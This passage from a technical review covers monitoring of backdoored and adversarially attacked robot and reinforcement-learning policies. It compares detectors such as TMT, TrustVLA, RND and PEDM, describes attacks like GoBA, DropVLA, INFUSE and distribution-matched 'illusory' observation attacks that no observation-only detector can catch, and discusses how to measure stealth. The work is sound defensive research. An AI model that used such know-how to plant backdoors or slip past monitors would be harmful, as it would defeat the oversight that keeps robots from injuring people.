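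Detection speed also differed between attacks. Among the triggered rollouts that TMT detected, the average delay was 0 queries for BadVLA, 0.28 for GoBA and 5.68 for DropVLA. An alarm five or six queries after a DropVLA trigger would usually come after the robot has dropped the object. It could still stop the robot from trying again, but it would be too late to prevent harm from the first drop if the object was dangerous, such as a knife.

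The alarms for GoBA usually came before the robot had done much, so TMT, like the lava detector, may have reacted to an unusual object rather than an active backdoor. The token model failed on unseen tasks, which is some evidence that it wasn't simply reacting to the box, but the transition model could still have been.

### Why competent behaviour hides a wrong goal

Some methods in the comparison were designed to detect robot failures. They learn what normal execution looks like and raise an alarm when the robot departs from it. This approach is well suited to detecting BadVLA, which makes the robot move away from the objects it should handle. One of these methods, ReDiffuser, detected 100% of BadVLA rollouts on unseen tasks.

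ReDiffuser's detection rate against GoBA was only 15.14%. The robot approaches, grasps, carries and puts down an object using movements that also occur in clean rollouts, so a detector that looks for failed grasps or strange movements will miss the attack. Only the choice of object is wrong, and whether it is wrong depends on the instruction.

Random network distillation (RND) trains one network on normal data to reproduce the outputs of another, whose weights are random and fixed. The error is usually larger on unfamiliar data. In these experiments, RND used only the robot's state and did worse than chance at detecting GoBA on unseen tasks, with an AUC of 0.189. The clean rollout scored as more unusual than the triggered one in about 81% of pairs. This is probably because picking up a box resembles the movements in the training tasks, while doing a new task correctly may require new movements.

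When the researchers fitted the methods to all tasks, RND's AUC rose to 0.972 and it detected 85.8% of GoBA rollouts, with 3.4% false alarms. These detectors can therefore catch a coherent wrong goal, but this becomes hard when the defender doesn't know what the correct behaviour looks like.

TMT's advantage also depends on the policy. On unseen tasks with GoBA, it detected 87.67% of triggered rollouts with the π0.5 policy and 83.33% with VLA-Adapter, with false alarm rates below 1%. But the failure detector FIPER detected 86.67% on π0.5, with 8% false alarms, and ReDiffuser detected 79.67% on VLA-Adapter, with 1.33% false alarms. Attackers are still developing this kind of backdoor. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) redirect similar policies to a multi-step task of the attacker's choice by poisoning only 1% of the training data.

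### Good rankings with bad thresholds

STRIP blends observations and checks whether the output still varies. It had an AUC of 0.94 for GoBA on unseen tasks but detected only 4% of triggered rollouts. Both figures can be correct because the AUC depends only on how the scores rank, while the detection rate also depends on the threshold.

For example, suppose clean rollouts on familiar tasks score up to 10, so the defender sets the threshold at 10. On new tasks, clean rollouts score between 1 and 4 and triggered ones between 5 and 9. Every triggered rollout scores higher than every clean one, so the AUC is 1, but no rollout on the new tasks, clean or triggered, reaches the threshold. STRIP's results fit this pattern, since it also raised no false alarms.

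Because the AUC is 0.94, there must be a better threshold that detects at least 70% of triggered rollouts with a 20% false positive rate. False positive rates above 20% can contribute at most 0.8 to the area, so at least 0.14 must come from rates below 20%, which requires the detection rate to reach at least 0.14/0.2 = 70%. But the defender would need clean rollouts from the new tasks to find that threshold. On familiar tasks, STRIP's AUC was almost the same, at 0.949, and it detected 80.4% of triggered rollouts with a 3% false positive rate.

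TMT has a milder version of this problem. Its AUC for DropVLA on unseen tasks was 1.000, so a better threshold would have caught nearly all triggered rollouts instead of 73.6%.

### A test on a real robot

Detectors were also tested on a real robot arm controlled by π0.5 with a GoBA backdoor, across four pick-and-place tasks. In one task, the robot should put a carrot in a pot, but it picks up a knife instead when an eggplant is present. The detectors were fitted to two tasks and tested on the other two, with 30 rollouts per task.

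In the real-robot test, TMT detected every triggered rollout without a false alarm, but so did RND, which is much simpler. The test shows that monitoring can work outside a simulator, but gives no reason to prefer TMT over RND. Its four tasks may have been too similar to reveal a difference between the methods. In the simulated GoBA test with π0.5, RND detected no triggered rollouts and flagged 24.67% of clean ones. The real-robot sample is also small, and if it included 60 clean rollouts, a result of no false alarms is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 5%.

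Another method, DUP-MS, also had an AUC of 1.000 on the real robot but flagged two thirds of the clean rollouts because its threshold was too low. STRIP's threshold in the simulator was too high. STRIP was not tested on the real robot because it runs the policy several times per observation, which took too long. TMT's token model takes about 3 milliseconds per query.

### TrustVLA and its dependence on the attack

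Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, look for a different internal sign. At each layer, they apply the policy's final output stage to every token, which gives a score z_k for each of V possible outputs. They then calculate an uncertainty value for the token:

u = V/(2V + Σₖ exp(z_k))

When V = 3, u is 3/9 = 0.33 for exponentials of 1, 1 and 1, and 3/28 = 0.11 for exponentials of 20, 1 and 1. Uncertainty varies between parts of the image in a clean scene, but Fu and colleagues found that triggers make it low and nearly uniform. If a trigger multiplied all the exponentials in this example by 10, the two values would fall to 0.08 and 0.01, and the difference between them would shrink from 0.23 to 0.07.

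TrustVLA combines five measures of this kind into one score and uses clean rollouts to set the alarm threshold. After an alarm, it hides small groups of image patches, at most 16 of 256, and checks whether the score returns to normal. If it does, TrustVLA paints over that area and lets the policy continue; otherwise, it stops the robot.

Fu and colleagues tested TrustVLA against two attacks, BadVLA and INFUSE. INFUSE, from *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026), targets parts of the network that later training barely changes. It still worked in 95.3% of cases after users had trained the policy further on clean LIBERO data, so such training isn't a reliable defence. TrustVLA detected 99.5% of 2,000 BadVLA rollouts and all 2,000 INFUSE rollouts, with no false alarms in 2,000 clean rollouts for each attack. When TrustVLA painted over the BadVLA trigger, the policy's success rate rose from 0% to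 between 84% and 97.6%, depending on the set of tasks.

The TrustVLA experiments also included a control that the lava experiment lacked. The backdoored policy saw a harmless white patch in 20 rollouts and a harmless grey one in another 20, and TrustVLA raised no alarms. This suggests that TrustVLA doesn't react to every unfamiliar patch.

However, TrustVLA did poorly against the other two attacks when *TMT* compared the methods:

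| Attack | Familiar tasks: detected | Familiar tasks: false alarms | Unseen tasks: detected | Unseen tasks: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.2% | 100% | 0.57% |
| GoBA | 18.6% | 22.2% | 18% | 50.86% |
| DropVLA | 10% | 21.88% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

When tested on GoBA, TrustVLA flagged clean rollouts more often than triggered ones. The way the attacks work is a more likely explanation than unfamiliar tasks, which can't be the main reason because TrustVLA also failed on familiar ones. BadVLA trains the network to represent triggered images very differently from clean ones, which leaves a large internal change to detect. GoBA only adds demonstrations in which the robot handles a box, so the network can process the box like any other object.

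TMT used its own adaptation of TrustVLA for this comparison, so TrustVLA's developers might have achieved better results. But the adaptation worked well on BadVLA, and Fu and colleagues include physical objects among the triggers TrustVLA should handle. They identified the pattern of low, uniform uncertainty by studying BadVLA and INFUSE, so it may be specific to similar attacks.

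## Detecting adversarial opponents and perturbed observations

An attacker can also manipulate a policy that has no backdoor, either by training an opponent to exploit the policy's weaknesses or by altering the policy's observations. Screening can't find these attacks in advance because nobody has tampered with the policy, so the defender has to rely on monitoring.

### Opponents that win by behaving oddly

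*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2019) trained adversarial opponents against fixed victim policies in four games between simulated robots. The victims came from a public collection and had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps against earlier versions of their opponents. The attacker could play against a victim without limit but couldn't read its weights or activations. Because the victim no longer changed, the attacker could treat it as part of the environment and use ordinary reinforcement learning. The adversarial opponent received a positive reward for winning and a negative one for losing or drawing. It trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the victim.

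In the game You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while the opponent tries to stop it. The trained opponent drops to the ground in a contorted position and never stands up, yet the runner falls over without any contact. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues "masked" the runner by replacing the opponent's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical starting position.

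| Runner | Normal opponent wins | Adversarial opponent wins |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Masked | 78% | 1% |

Masking the runner's view of its opponent makes it worse against a normal opponent but almost unbeatable against the adversarial one. The adversarial opponent therefore wins by influencing what the runner sees rather than by blocking it.

The attack was weaker in sumo wrestling, where a robot that falls over loses immediately. The opponent learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the opponent won only 62% and 45% of games, less than the best normal opponents. The opponent did much worse in a version with four-legged robots, where its joint positions make up 15 of the victim's inputs instead of 24. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is easier to attack when the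 opponent controls more of its inputs.

### The likelihood of the victim's activations

Gleave and colleagues also examined the victims' neurons. They recorded 128 activations per step, from two layers of 64 neurons, for 20,000 steps against each opponent. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of bell curves, to the activations from games against one normal opponent. The score of a new set of activations h is its log-likelihood,

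log p(h) = log Σₖ wₖ N(h; μₖ, Σₖ)

where N is the density of a normal distribution with mean μₖ and covariance Σₖ, and the weights wₖ add up to one. The mixture had 20 components.

Suppose a single neuron's activation is usually near −0.6 when the runner's path is free and near 0.6 when an opponent is close. A mixture of two equally weighted components, with means of −0.6 and 0.6 and standard deviations of 0.1, describes this well. An activation of 0.6 then has a log-likelihood of 0.7, while an activation of 0 has one of −16.6. The quantile detector of Vyas and colleagues would miss the activation of 0, because it lies well inside the neuron's normal range of about −0.78 to 0.78. A mixture can detect values in a gap between normal ones and unusual combinations of activations across neurons. It needs a lot of data, though, because with 128 neurons and 20 components it has about 168,000 parameters.

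The adversarial opponents produced the least likely activations, followed closely by opponents that moved at random. Activations against two other normal opponents were almost as likely as held-out activations against the original opponent, except in humanoid sumo, where they were as unlikely as those against random opponents. Gleave and colleagues compared average likelihoods but did not set a threshold for flagging attacks, so their results don't show how many attacks a detector based on this score would catch.

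### What an unfamiliar activation means when nothing was planted

Unlikely activations don't necessarily mean the policy is failing. Random opponents won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo, although the victim's activations were nearly as unusual as under attack. A low likelihood means that the policy is in an unfamiliar situation, which, based on the sumo result, may just be a normal opponent with a different style. A defender should therefore fit the mixture to games against many normal opponents and test it on others.

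A backdoored policy responds to its trigger differently than a clean policy would. An opponent can also attack a policy that has no backdoor, using inputs that its training hardly covered. Most of the policy's responses to such inputs may be harmless, but the opponent can search for inputs that produce harmful ones.

This also makes the problem harder to fix. Gleave and colleagues trained the runner further against the adversarial opponent, which cut the opponent's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But when they trained a new opponent against the retrained runner, it won at least as often as the first one had originally. The new opponent won by lying on the ground and tripping the runner, so retraining may at least have removed the weakness to confusing observations.

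A defender can respond to an alarm without knowing its cause. In You Shall Not Pass, the monitor could switch to the masked runner whenever activations become unlikely. Switching after a false alarm would lower the runner's chance of winning from 53% to 22%, while switching after a correct one would raise it from 14% to 99%. If the alarm came at the start of a game, switching would improve the runner's overall chance of winning whenever the probability that the opponent was adversarial exceeded about 27%. Few tasks have such a fallback. A car, for example, can't ignore other traffic.

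Another option is to monitor the other agents' actions. *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025) trains a model of how likely each action is for a normal robot and flags robots whose average log-likelihood is too low. It detected 88.3% of one type of aggressive robot, or 96.1% excluding those that failed to do any harm. However, averaging can mask earlier abnormal behavior. In one scenario, the method correctly flagged a robot at the start, but the robot then behaved normally long enough to bring its average back above the threshold.

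### Comparing an observed frame with a predicted one

According to the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), altering observations is one of the most studied attacks on reinforcement learning policies. The changes can be too small to see, but a defender can look for them by checking whether each observation follows from the previous ones.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, trained a network to predict the next screen of an Atari game from the preceding screens and actions. At each step, the policy processes both the observed screen x and the predicted screen x̂, and the detector computes

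D = Σₐ |π(a|x) − π(a|x̂)|

It raises an alarm if D exceeds a threshold. Suppose the policy would choose between three actions with probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) on the predicted screen. If the observed screen gives (0.65, 0.2, 0.15), D is only 0.1. If it gives (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), D is 1.4, out of a maximum of 2. Because the method compares action probabilities instead of pixels, small errors in the prediction don't matter unless they affect the policy's choice.

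Lin and colleagues trained the predictor on a million screens per game and tested the detector on five games against three standard methods for computing adversarial examples. The attacker altered half of all screens, changing each pixel by at most 0.003. The detector compared favourably with three detectors that examine one image at a time. After an alarm, the policy can act on the predicted screen, which let it keep much of its performance even when the attacker altered a large share of the screens.

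During a long attack, the predictor's input also contains altered screens. This caused little trouble because the attacker didn't know about the detector and had designed the changes to fool only the policy. The method depends on accurate predictions, and in Pong, detection improved as the predictor's training progressed. Lin and colleagues consider the method suitable for games and controlled settings such as a robot laboratory, but not yet for the open world.

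This detector would probably be less useful against a backdoor with a visible patch. Once the patch has been on the screen for a few steps, the predictor may include it in its prediction of the next screen. The policy would then choose the attacker's action on both the predicted and the actual screen, and D would be small.

### Checking transitions against the environment's dynamics

A defender can also compare the states themselves, without involving the policy. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, call their detector PEDM. It uses five networks, each of which predicts a normal distribution for the next state from the current state and action. The detector draws 200 samples from each and compares all 1,000 with the state that follows. With D numbers per state, the score is

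score = minᵢ (1/D) Σⱼ (ŝᵢⱼ − sⱼ)²

where ŝᵢⱼ is the jth number of sample i and s is the observed next state. Taking the minimum means that a transition counts as normal if at least one sample is close to it.

For example, suppose the state is a cart's position and speed, and three samples are (0.10, 1.00), (0.11, 0.98) and (0.09, 1.02). If the observed state is (0.11, 0.99), the score is 0.00005. If an attacker changes the position to 0.30, the score is 0.0181, 362 times as high. A position of 0.30 may be normal for the cart, but the cart couldn't have reached it in one step.

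Haider and colleagues fitted PEDM to 50 rollouts per task and introduced disturbances, such as heavier body parts or an external force, at random times. For severe disturbances, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.96 in four tasks. For changes of about 1%, it was between 0.47 and 0.58, but these changes had almost no effect on the policy's reward. PEDM detected strong sensor noise almost perfectly but was worse at detecting slow sensor drift. The AUC for drift was 0.57 in CartPole and 0.63 for a walking robot, probably because each step of a slow drift is close to a possible transition.

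Choosing a threshold from clean data was difficult. Using the highest clean score gave an F1 of 0.92 in CartPole but only 0.60 in HalfCheetah. Using the average clean score raised the HalfCheetah F1 to 0.83. HalfCheetah has longer rollouts, so its clean data contained more extreme values, which raised the maximum.

### Detection work in 2025 and 2026

Recent detectors are faster and have been evaluated more strictly. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared 15 detectors in six environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. The paper's own detector, ACTI, had the highest average AUC. It uses one network to predict the next state and another to infer the previous state.

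| Detector | AUC | Clean steps flagged when detecting 95% of abnormal ones | Average delay | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 steps | 1.7 µs |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 steps | 222 µs |

Mittag and colleagues recommend dropping the backward network, because a version with only the forward network had a similar AUC and raised the alarm about two steps earlier. Much of ACTI's advantage comes from comparing each score with the clean average for the same time step and then averaging the last 20 results.

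The comparison by time step matters because a detector's scores often change during a rollout even when nothing is wrong. If an evaluator compares scores before and after an attack begins, this drift can look like successful detection. Eight of the 15 detectors, including PEDM and ACTI, could distinguish the later part of a clean rollout from the earlier part. Mittag and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing each abnormal step with the same step of a matching clean rollout. In an earlier test with *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), the benchmark they use, this correction reduced one detector's AUC from 0.90 to 0.54. Haider and colleagues compared steps within the same rollout, but the near-chance AUCs for their minor disturbances suggest that drift didn't inflate their results much.

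*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) also supports the use of simpler detectors. It uses only the average over a rollout and its similarity to a summary of the training data, and reports accuracy about 5 percentage points above strong competitors with about 600 times less computation. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) defines an anomaly as a change in the transition probabilities and uses conformal prediction, which sets thresholds from clean data with a statistical guarantee.

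Researchers also still use activations. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (2026) describes MDX, a 2024 method that groups a policy's internal features by action and measures the Mahalanobis distance from each group. MDX aims to detect adversarial, random, and unfamiliar observations. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) flags compromised agents in multi-agent systems when their activations are far from the normal average.

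The comparison by Mittag and colleagues covers faults such as noise, missing sensor values and stuck motors, not attackers who choose their changes to avoid detection. One of the harder faults, delayed observations, gives some idea of what such an attacker could do. When the policy received observations from a few steps earlier, ACTI's AUC was only about 0.68 in two of the environments. Delayed observations are genuine states in a plausible order, so they contain little that a method could detect.

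### The limit for tests on observations alone

*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) considers attacks that alter a policy's observations but leave the distribution of whole sequences of observations and actions unchanged. A detector that uses only these sequences can do no better than guessing, because the set of sequences on which it raises an alarm is equally likely with and without the attack.

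For example, suppose a robot starts in the left room in a third of its runs and in the right room in the rest. If an attacker always swaps left and right in the readings, the robot seems to start on the left in two thirds of its runs, which a defender will eventually notice. But if the altered readings still show the left room a third of the time, and everything later in each run is consistent with them, the record looks exactly like a genuine one, even though many of its readings may be false.

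If the match is only approximate, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality gives

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + √(D(P‖Q)/2)

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. With a divergence of 0.02 per rollout, no detector can have a true positive rate more than 10 percentage points above its false positive rate after one rollout. Divergences of independent rollouts add up, so after 50 rollouts the limit rises to 71 points. Small imperfections can therefore give an attacker away over time, while a perfect match never does.

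If the observations during an attack follow their usual distribution, the policy's activations do too, because the network computes them from the observations. Reading the neurons therefore doesn't help detect the attack. A dormant backdoor is different because the attacker has changed the network itself.

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested this using PEDM, with the threshold set to flag about 3% of clean rollouts. The "ordinary attack" in the table lowers the policy's reward as much as possible within a limit on the size of the changes.

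| Task | Flagged: no attack | Flagged: ordinary attack | Flagged: matched observations | Reward: no attack | Reward: matched observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3.2% | 100% | 3.0% | −189 | −1,205 |
| CartPole | 3.2% | 100% | 3.1% | 500 | 30 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.1% | 100% | 2.9% | 2,595 | 6 |
| Hopper | 2.8% | 95.6% | 3.1% | 958 | 679 |

PEDM flagged matched observations no more often than clean ones, as the theory predicts. People also struggled to detect observations that were matched closely but not perfectly. Ten participants found 32% of videos showing these observations suspicious, compared with 34% of clean videos and 81% of videos showing the ordinary attack.

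Having to match the distribution seen without an attack restricts the attacker, which is probably why the policy lost only 29% of its reward on Hopper. The attacker also needs a very good model of the environment and control over everything the policy observes. Both are easier to get in a simulator than on a real robot.

Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, analyse how good the attacker's model has to be. Their detector also uses rewards. Let Q̂(x, u) be the agent's estimate of the total future reward after action u in state x, and V̂(x) its estimate for the best action. For every step, the detector computes

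d = Q̂(x, u) − r − γV̂(x′)

where r is the reward, x′ the next observed state and γ the discount factor. It averages d separately for each pair of state and action, and raises an alarm if any average is larger in size than (1 + γ)ε, where ε is an upper limit on the error in Q̂. With enough data, this detects the attack without false alarms if

Φ > 2(1 + γ)ε

Here Φ is the smallest shift in expected value, over all pairs, that errors in the attacker's model cause. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, Φ must exceed 1.9, so the agent has to know its environment sufficiently better than the attacker does. If the attacker's model is perfect, Φ is 0 and the guarantee no longer holds, which matches the limit Franzmeyer and colleagues describe. The guarantee also fails if the attacker models just one pair perfectly, although the detector may still pick up errors in the others.

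To get around the limit, a defender needs information the attacker doesn't control. Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend protecting the observation channels and the hardware. For a warehouse robot, a ceiling camera with a separate connection to the monitor could show that the robot is in a different aisle from the one its sensors report.

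## Measuring stealth and the accuracy of a detector

An attack that leaves the distribution of observations unchanged is stealthy in an exact sense, because no test on the observations can reveal it. Most papers use "stealthy" in a weaker sense, and they measure different things. A claim of stealth therefore means little unless the paper specifies what it measured and who the observer is.

### What papers measure when they claim stealth

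The most common measure is the return without a trigger. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* defines a stealthy attack as one that keeps this quantity small:

E[ |V_{π†}(s) − V_π(s)| ]

Here V is the expected total reward in the clean task, π† is a backdoored policy, and π is a clean policy from the same training algorithm. The formula averages over states and training runs. The experiments report a simpler measure, the average return from normal starting states, which can hide differences between policies. If a backdoored policy earns 10 points more than a clean one from half of the starting states and 10 points less from the other half, the average returns are equal, but the formula gives 10.

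*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* uses a similar formula but notes that the most relevant definition depends on the application. In tasks with safety limits, for example, *PNAct* (2025) also requires the backdoored policy to respect those limits when no trigger is present. Otherwise a delivery robot could earn its usual reward while driving dangerously close to people.

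Requiring equal action probabilities is a stricter standard. Ma and colleagues' definition covers every state without a trigger, while Uddin and colleagues require agreement only in the states that the clean policy visits. A backdoored policy could meet Uddin and colleagues' standard and still act strangely in other states, so a defender might catch it by starting it in unusual positions. Other claims of stealth are based on similar states and activations, as in *UNIDOOR*'s plots.

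Stealth can also refer to the trigger. Wang and colleagues want human auditors to overlook it, so they keep the triggering movement as short as possible. Such stealth needs to be tested with people, because participants in the *Hide and Seek* (2022) user study noticed many altered images from attacks that researchers had described as stealthy. People usually missed noise spread over a whole image only if it was extremely weak, and most changes were easy to see on plain backgrounds such as a blue sky. Many game screens have large areas of a single colour, so triggers may be easier to see there than in photographs.

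Some papers measure stealth by how many training samples the attack alters. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* considers an attack stealthier if it puts the trigger in a smaller share of states, and used 0.3% in its Atari experiments. But its attack also randomises the agent's actions for several steps whenever the agent ignores the trigger, which affected up to another 0.23% of steps. A fair count includes those steps too. This kind of stealth matters only if somebody inspects the training, which a user who downloads a finished policy can't do.

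Finally, some papers call a backdoor stealthy because specific detectors missed it. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) reject this definition because detectors are incomplete and keep changing. A backdoor that gets past today's detectors may still leave traces that a later one can use.

### How the measures disagree

Tajalli and colleagues compared ten backdoor attacks on image classifiers. They measured how much the trigger changes the image, how far triggered images lie from clean ones inside the network, and how strongly the backdoor depends on a few parts of the network. They then used rank correlations to check whether these measures rank the attacks in the same order (1 means the same order, −1 the reverse). Different measures of image change agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.69. Image change had a correlation of −0.09 with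 separation inside the network and −0.28 with dependence on a few parts. Attacks with less visible triggers therefore did not reliably have less visible backdoors inside the network, and no attack was the stealthiest by all three kinds of measure.

A backdoor can also look stealthy because it rarely works. One attack succeeded on 98% of triggered images and shifted their internal features by 1.36 on the study's scale. With fewer poisoned samples, the shift fell to 0.049, but the attack succeeded on only 5% of triggered images.

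For attacks on policies, *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar trade-off among a hard-to-see trigger, efficient poisoning and consistent value estimates. The verdicts can diverge widely, as in this invented example. A warehouse robot can reach the loading dock through a left or a right aisle of equal length, and spends half its steps in the aisle. A clean policy goes left 90% of the time, and a backdoored one goes right 90% of the time. The trigger is a large yellow sign.

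| Measure | Result | Stealthy? |
|---|---|---|
| Return without the trigger | 0.91 for both policies | Yes |
| Action probabilities where the aisles divide | Kullback-Leibler divergence of 1.76 | No |
| States visited | Total variation distance of 0.4 | No |
| People who notice the trigger | 19 of 20 | No |
| Altered training steps | 0.02% | Yes |
| Drift-score detector | Flags 6% of triggered rollouts and 5% of clean ones | Yes |
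| Neuron-counting detector | Flags 90% of triggered rollouts and 3% of clean ones | No |

Averaging over steps can also change the conclusion. If the robot chooses between the aisles at one step in 20 and the policies agree at every other step, the mean divergence per step is only 0.09. The robot's preference for the right aisle may have nothing to do with the backdoor, since another clean policy might also go right.

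### Why finding no difference is not evidence of equality

Papers often support a claim of equal return by showing that the difference is small or not statistically significant. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that this is a mistake, because a non-significant result can mean either that there is no meaningful difference or that the data are too few or too variable to show one.

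An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin Δ, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The test then assumes that the true difference is at least that large, and the data have to show otherwise. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the standard version, which consists of two one-sided tests:

t_L = (M₁ − M₂ + Δ)/SE and t_U = (M₁ − M₂ − Δ)/SE

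M₁ and M₂ are the two averages, and SE = √(SD₁²/n₁ + SD₂²/n₂) is the standard error of their difference. The researcher concludes that the groups are equivalent if t_L is above the critical value and t_U is below the negative of that value. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −Δ and Δ.

The published returns for Daze, the attack in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, show why this matters. The table uses a margin of 10% of the clean return, chosen here for illustration. It assumes that the standard deviations measure the spread across the five training runs in each group.

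| Task | Clean return | Backdoored return | 90% interval for the difference | Equivalent within 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 476.5 ± 9.4 | 465.6 ± 31.1 | −8.5% to +3.9% | Yes |
| HalfCheetah | 1,736.3 ± 95.2 | 1,627.8 ± 100.0 | −12.9% to +0.4% | Not shown |
| Pacman | 628.7 ± 236.5 | 591.8 ± 169.3 | −45% to +33% | Not shown |

An ordinary t-test shows no significant difference in score in any of the three games and tasks, but only the Breakout data support the conclusion that the scores are equal. In Pacman, the backdoor could be reducing the policy's score by almost half. The paper reports "no drop in benign return" for its simulated robots, although the HalfCheetah average fell by 6%.

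The researcher has to fix the margin before seeing the results, because a wide enough margin makes any two groups equivalent. Drug regulators, as Tomek and colleagues mention, require the 90% interval for the ratio between two drugs to lie between 0.80 and 1.25. Where no such standard exists, Lakens suggests using the smallest difference that the available sample could reliably detect. This is a poor choice for claims of stealth, because researchers who trained fewer policies would get a wider margin and find it no harder to claim equality. The normal variation among clean policies is a better basis for the margin.

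*Kernel Tests of Equivalence* extends the idea from averages to whole distributions by testing whether their maximum mean discrepancy is below a margin θ. By the triangle inequality, the true discrepancy can't exceed the measured discrepancy plus the sampling errors of the two samples. The test estimates these errors by resampling, and the distributions count as equivalent if the total is below θ. The test assumes independent samples, so an evaluator should summarise each rollout as a single data point.

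A successful equivalence test is evidence only that a backdoor is hard to notice without its trigger, not that the policy is clean.

### Training runs and the clean-against-clean yardstick

Policies from the same training process can differ a lot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) trained ten HalfCheetah policies with identical settings but different random seeds, then divided them into two groups of five. The groups' learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). If one group had been backdoored, an evaluator might easily have attributed the difference to the backdoor.

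*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning with safety limits, shows how uncertain results from a few seeds are. With two seeds, the 95% confidence interval for a policy's final score or cost extended about 90% above and below the average. With three seeds this fell to 40%, and with five to 22%. Three seeds can also give similar results by chance. In two of the eight environments, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the results of the next 17 runs differed from those of the first three.

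*What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates how many training runs it takes to show that a difference is real. If scores have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across seeds, a 5-point difference requires 16 runs per group and a 2-point difference about 99. Testing one policy for longer doesn't help, because only the spread between separate training runs counts.

Showing equality takes slightly more data than showing a difference. Lakens gives the approximate number per group as

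n = 2(z_α + z_{β/2})²/d²

where d is the margin in standard deviations, α is the significance level, β is the chance of missing true equality, and each z is the matching cut-off of the normal distribution. For a 5% level and an 80% chance of success, a margin of 0.8 standard deviations requires 28 policies per group, and a margin of 0.5 requires 70. That is feasible in CartPole but very expensive for a large robot policy.

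An evaluator with one suspect policy can compare it with a set of clean policies. For each policy, including the suspect, the evaluator computes the average distance to all the others, then ranks the policies from largest average to smallest. If the suspect is no different from the clean policies, it is equally likely to have any rank. With 19 clean policies, it has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking first, so the evaluator needs at least 19 clean policies to reach significance at the 5% level.

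Suppose 12 of 19 clean warehouse policies prefer the left aisle and seven prefer the right. The suspect is at a distance of 0.4 from each of the 12 and 0 from each of the seven, so its average distance is 0.25. The seven clean policies that prefer the right aisle have the same average, so the suspect ties with them for the largest average distance, which gives p = 8/20 = 0.4. Clean policies that prefer different aisles are also 0.4 apart, so the suspect's distance of 0.4 from a single clean policy is ordinary variation and not evidence of a backdoor.

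Changes in activations also need to be compared with those in a clean model. Tajalli and colleagues measure how much the trigger changes each channel (a group of neurons in an image network) in the backdoored model, then divide this by the change in a clean model. A ratio near 1 means the trigger changes the channel about as much in the clean model, so the change is not a sign of a backdoor.

### Counting by step, rollout or policy

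A detector's error rates depend on whether each step or each rollout counts as one case. If a detector wrongly flags 3% of clean steps and its errors are independent, 99.8% of clean 200-step rollouts will contain at least one false alarm. To keep false alarms to 3% of rollouts, the rate per step would have to be about 0.015%. Real errors tend to cluster, which narrows the gap between the two rates, but an evaluator can't convert one into the other without knowing how the errors cluster.

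If a per-rollout detection rate counts any alarm during a triggered rollout as a detection, it also counts false alarms that came before the trigger appeared. Evaluators should count only alarms that come after the trigger appears.

An average over rollouts can also hide differences between policies. A detector that catches 92% of triggered rollouts from each of ten backdoored policies has the same average as one that catches all of them from nine policies and 20% from the tenth. A defender who had the tenth policy would miss 80% of triggered rollouts with the second detector. Reporting results separately for each policy would reveal this difference.

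### Delay, thresholds and new tasks

The average delay before an alarm can be misleading, because it leaves out the rollouts in which no alarm came. The share of triggered rollouts in which the alarm comes early enough for the system to stop before the harm is more useful. Suppose the harm happens five steps after the trigger appears. In ten triggered rollouts, the alarm comes after 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 8, 9 and 10 steps in eight, and never comes in the other two. The detection rate is 80% and the average delay is 4.5 steps, which is under the five-step limit, but the alarm comes before the harm in only five of the ten rollouts.

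The evaluator should set the threshold on clean rollouts not used to fit or test the detector. If the threshold is the kth highest of n clean scores, the expected false positive rate on similar new rollouts is k/(n + 1). With 100 rollouts and the third-highest score, this is about 3%, but the actual rate could easily be anywhere from 0.6% to 7%. With 1,000 rollouts and the 30th-highest score, the likely range narrows to between 2% and 4%.

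These figures hold only if later rollouts resemble the calibration data. On a new task, all the scores may shift, as happened with STRIP on robot policies. A fair test holds out whole tasks, sets the threshold on the remaining ones, and reports both error rates for each held-out task at that threshold.

### How many alarms are real

Even if the error rates hold up in use, most alarms may be false, because triggers are rare. Let b be the base rate, the share of rollouts that contain a trigger. The probability that an alarm is real is

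P(trigger | alarm) = TPR · b / (TPR · b + FPR · (1 − b))

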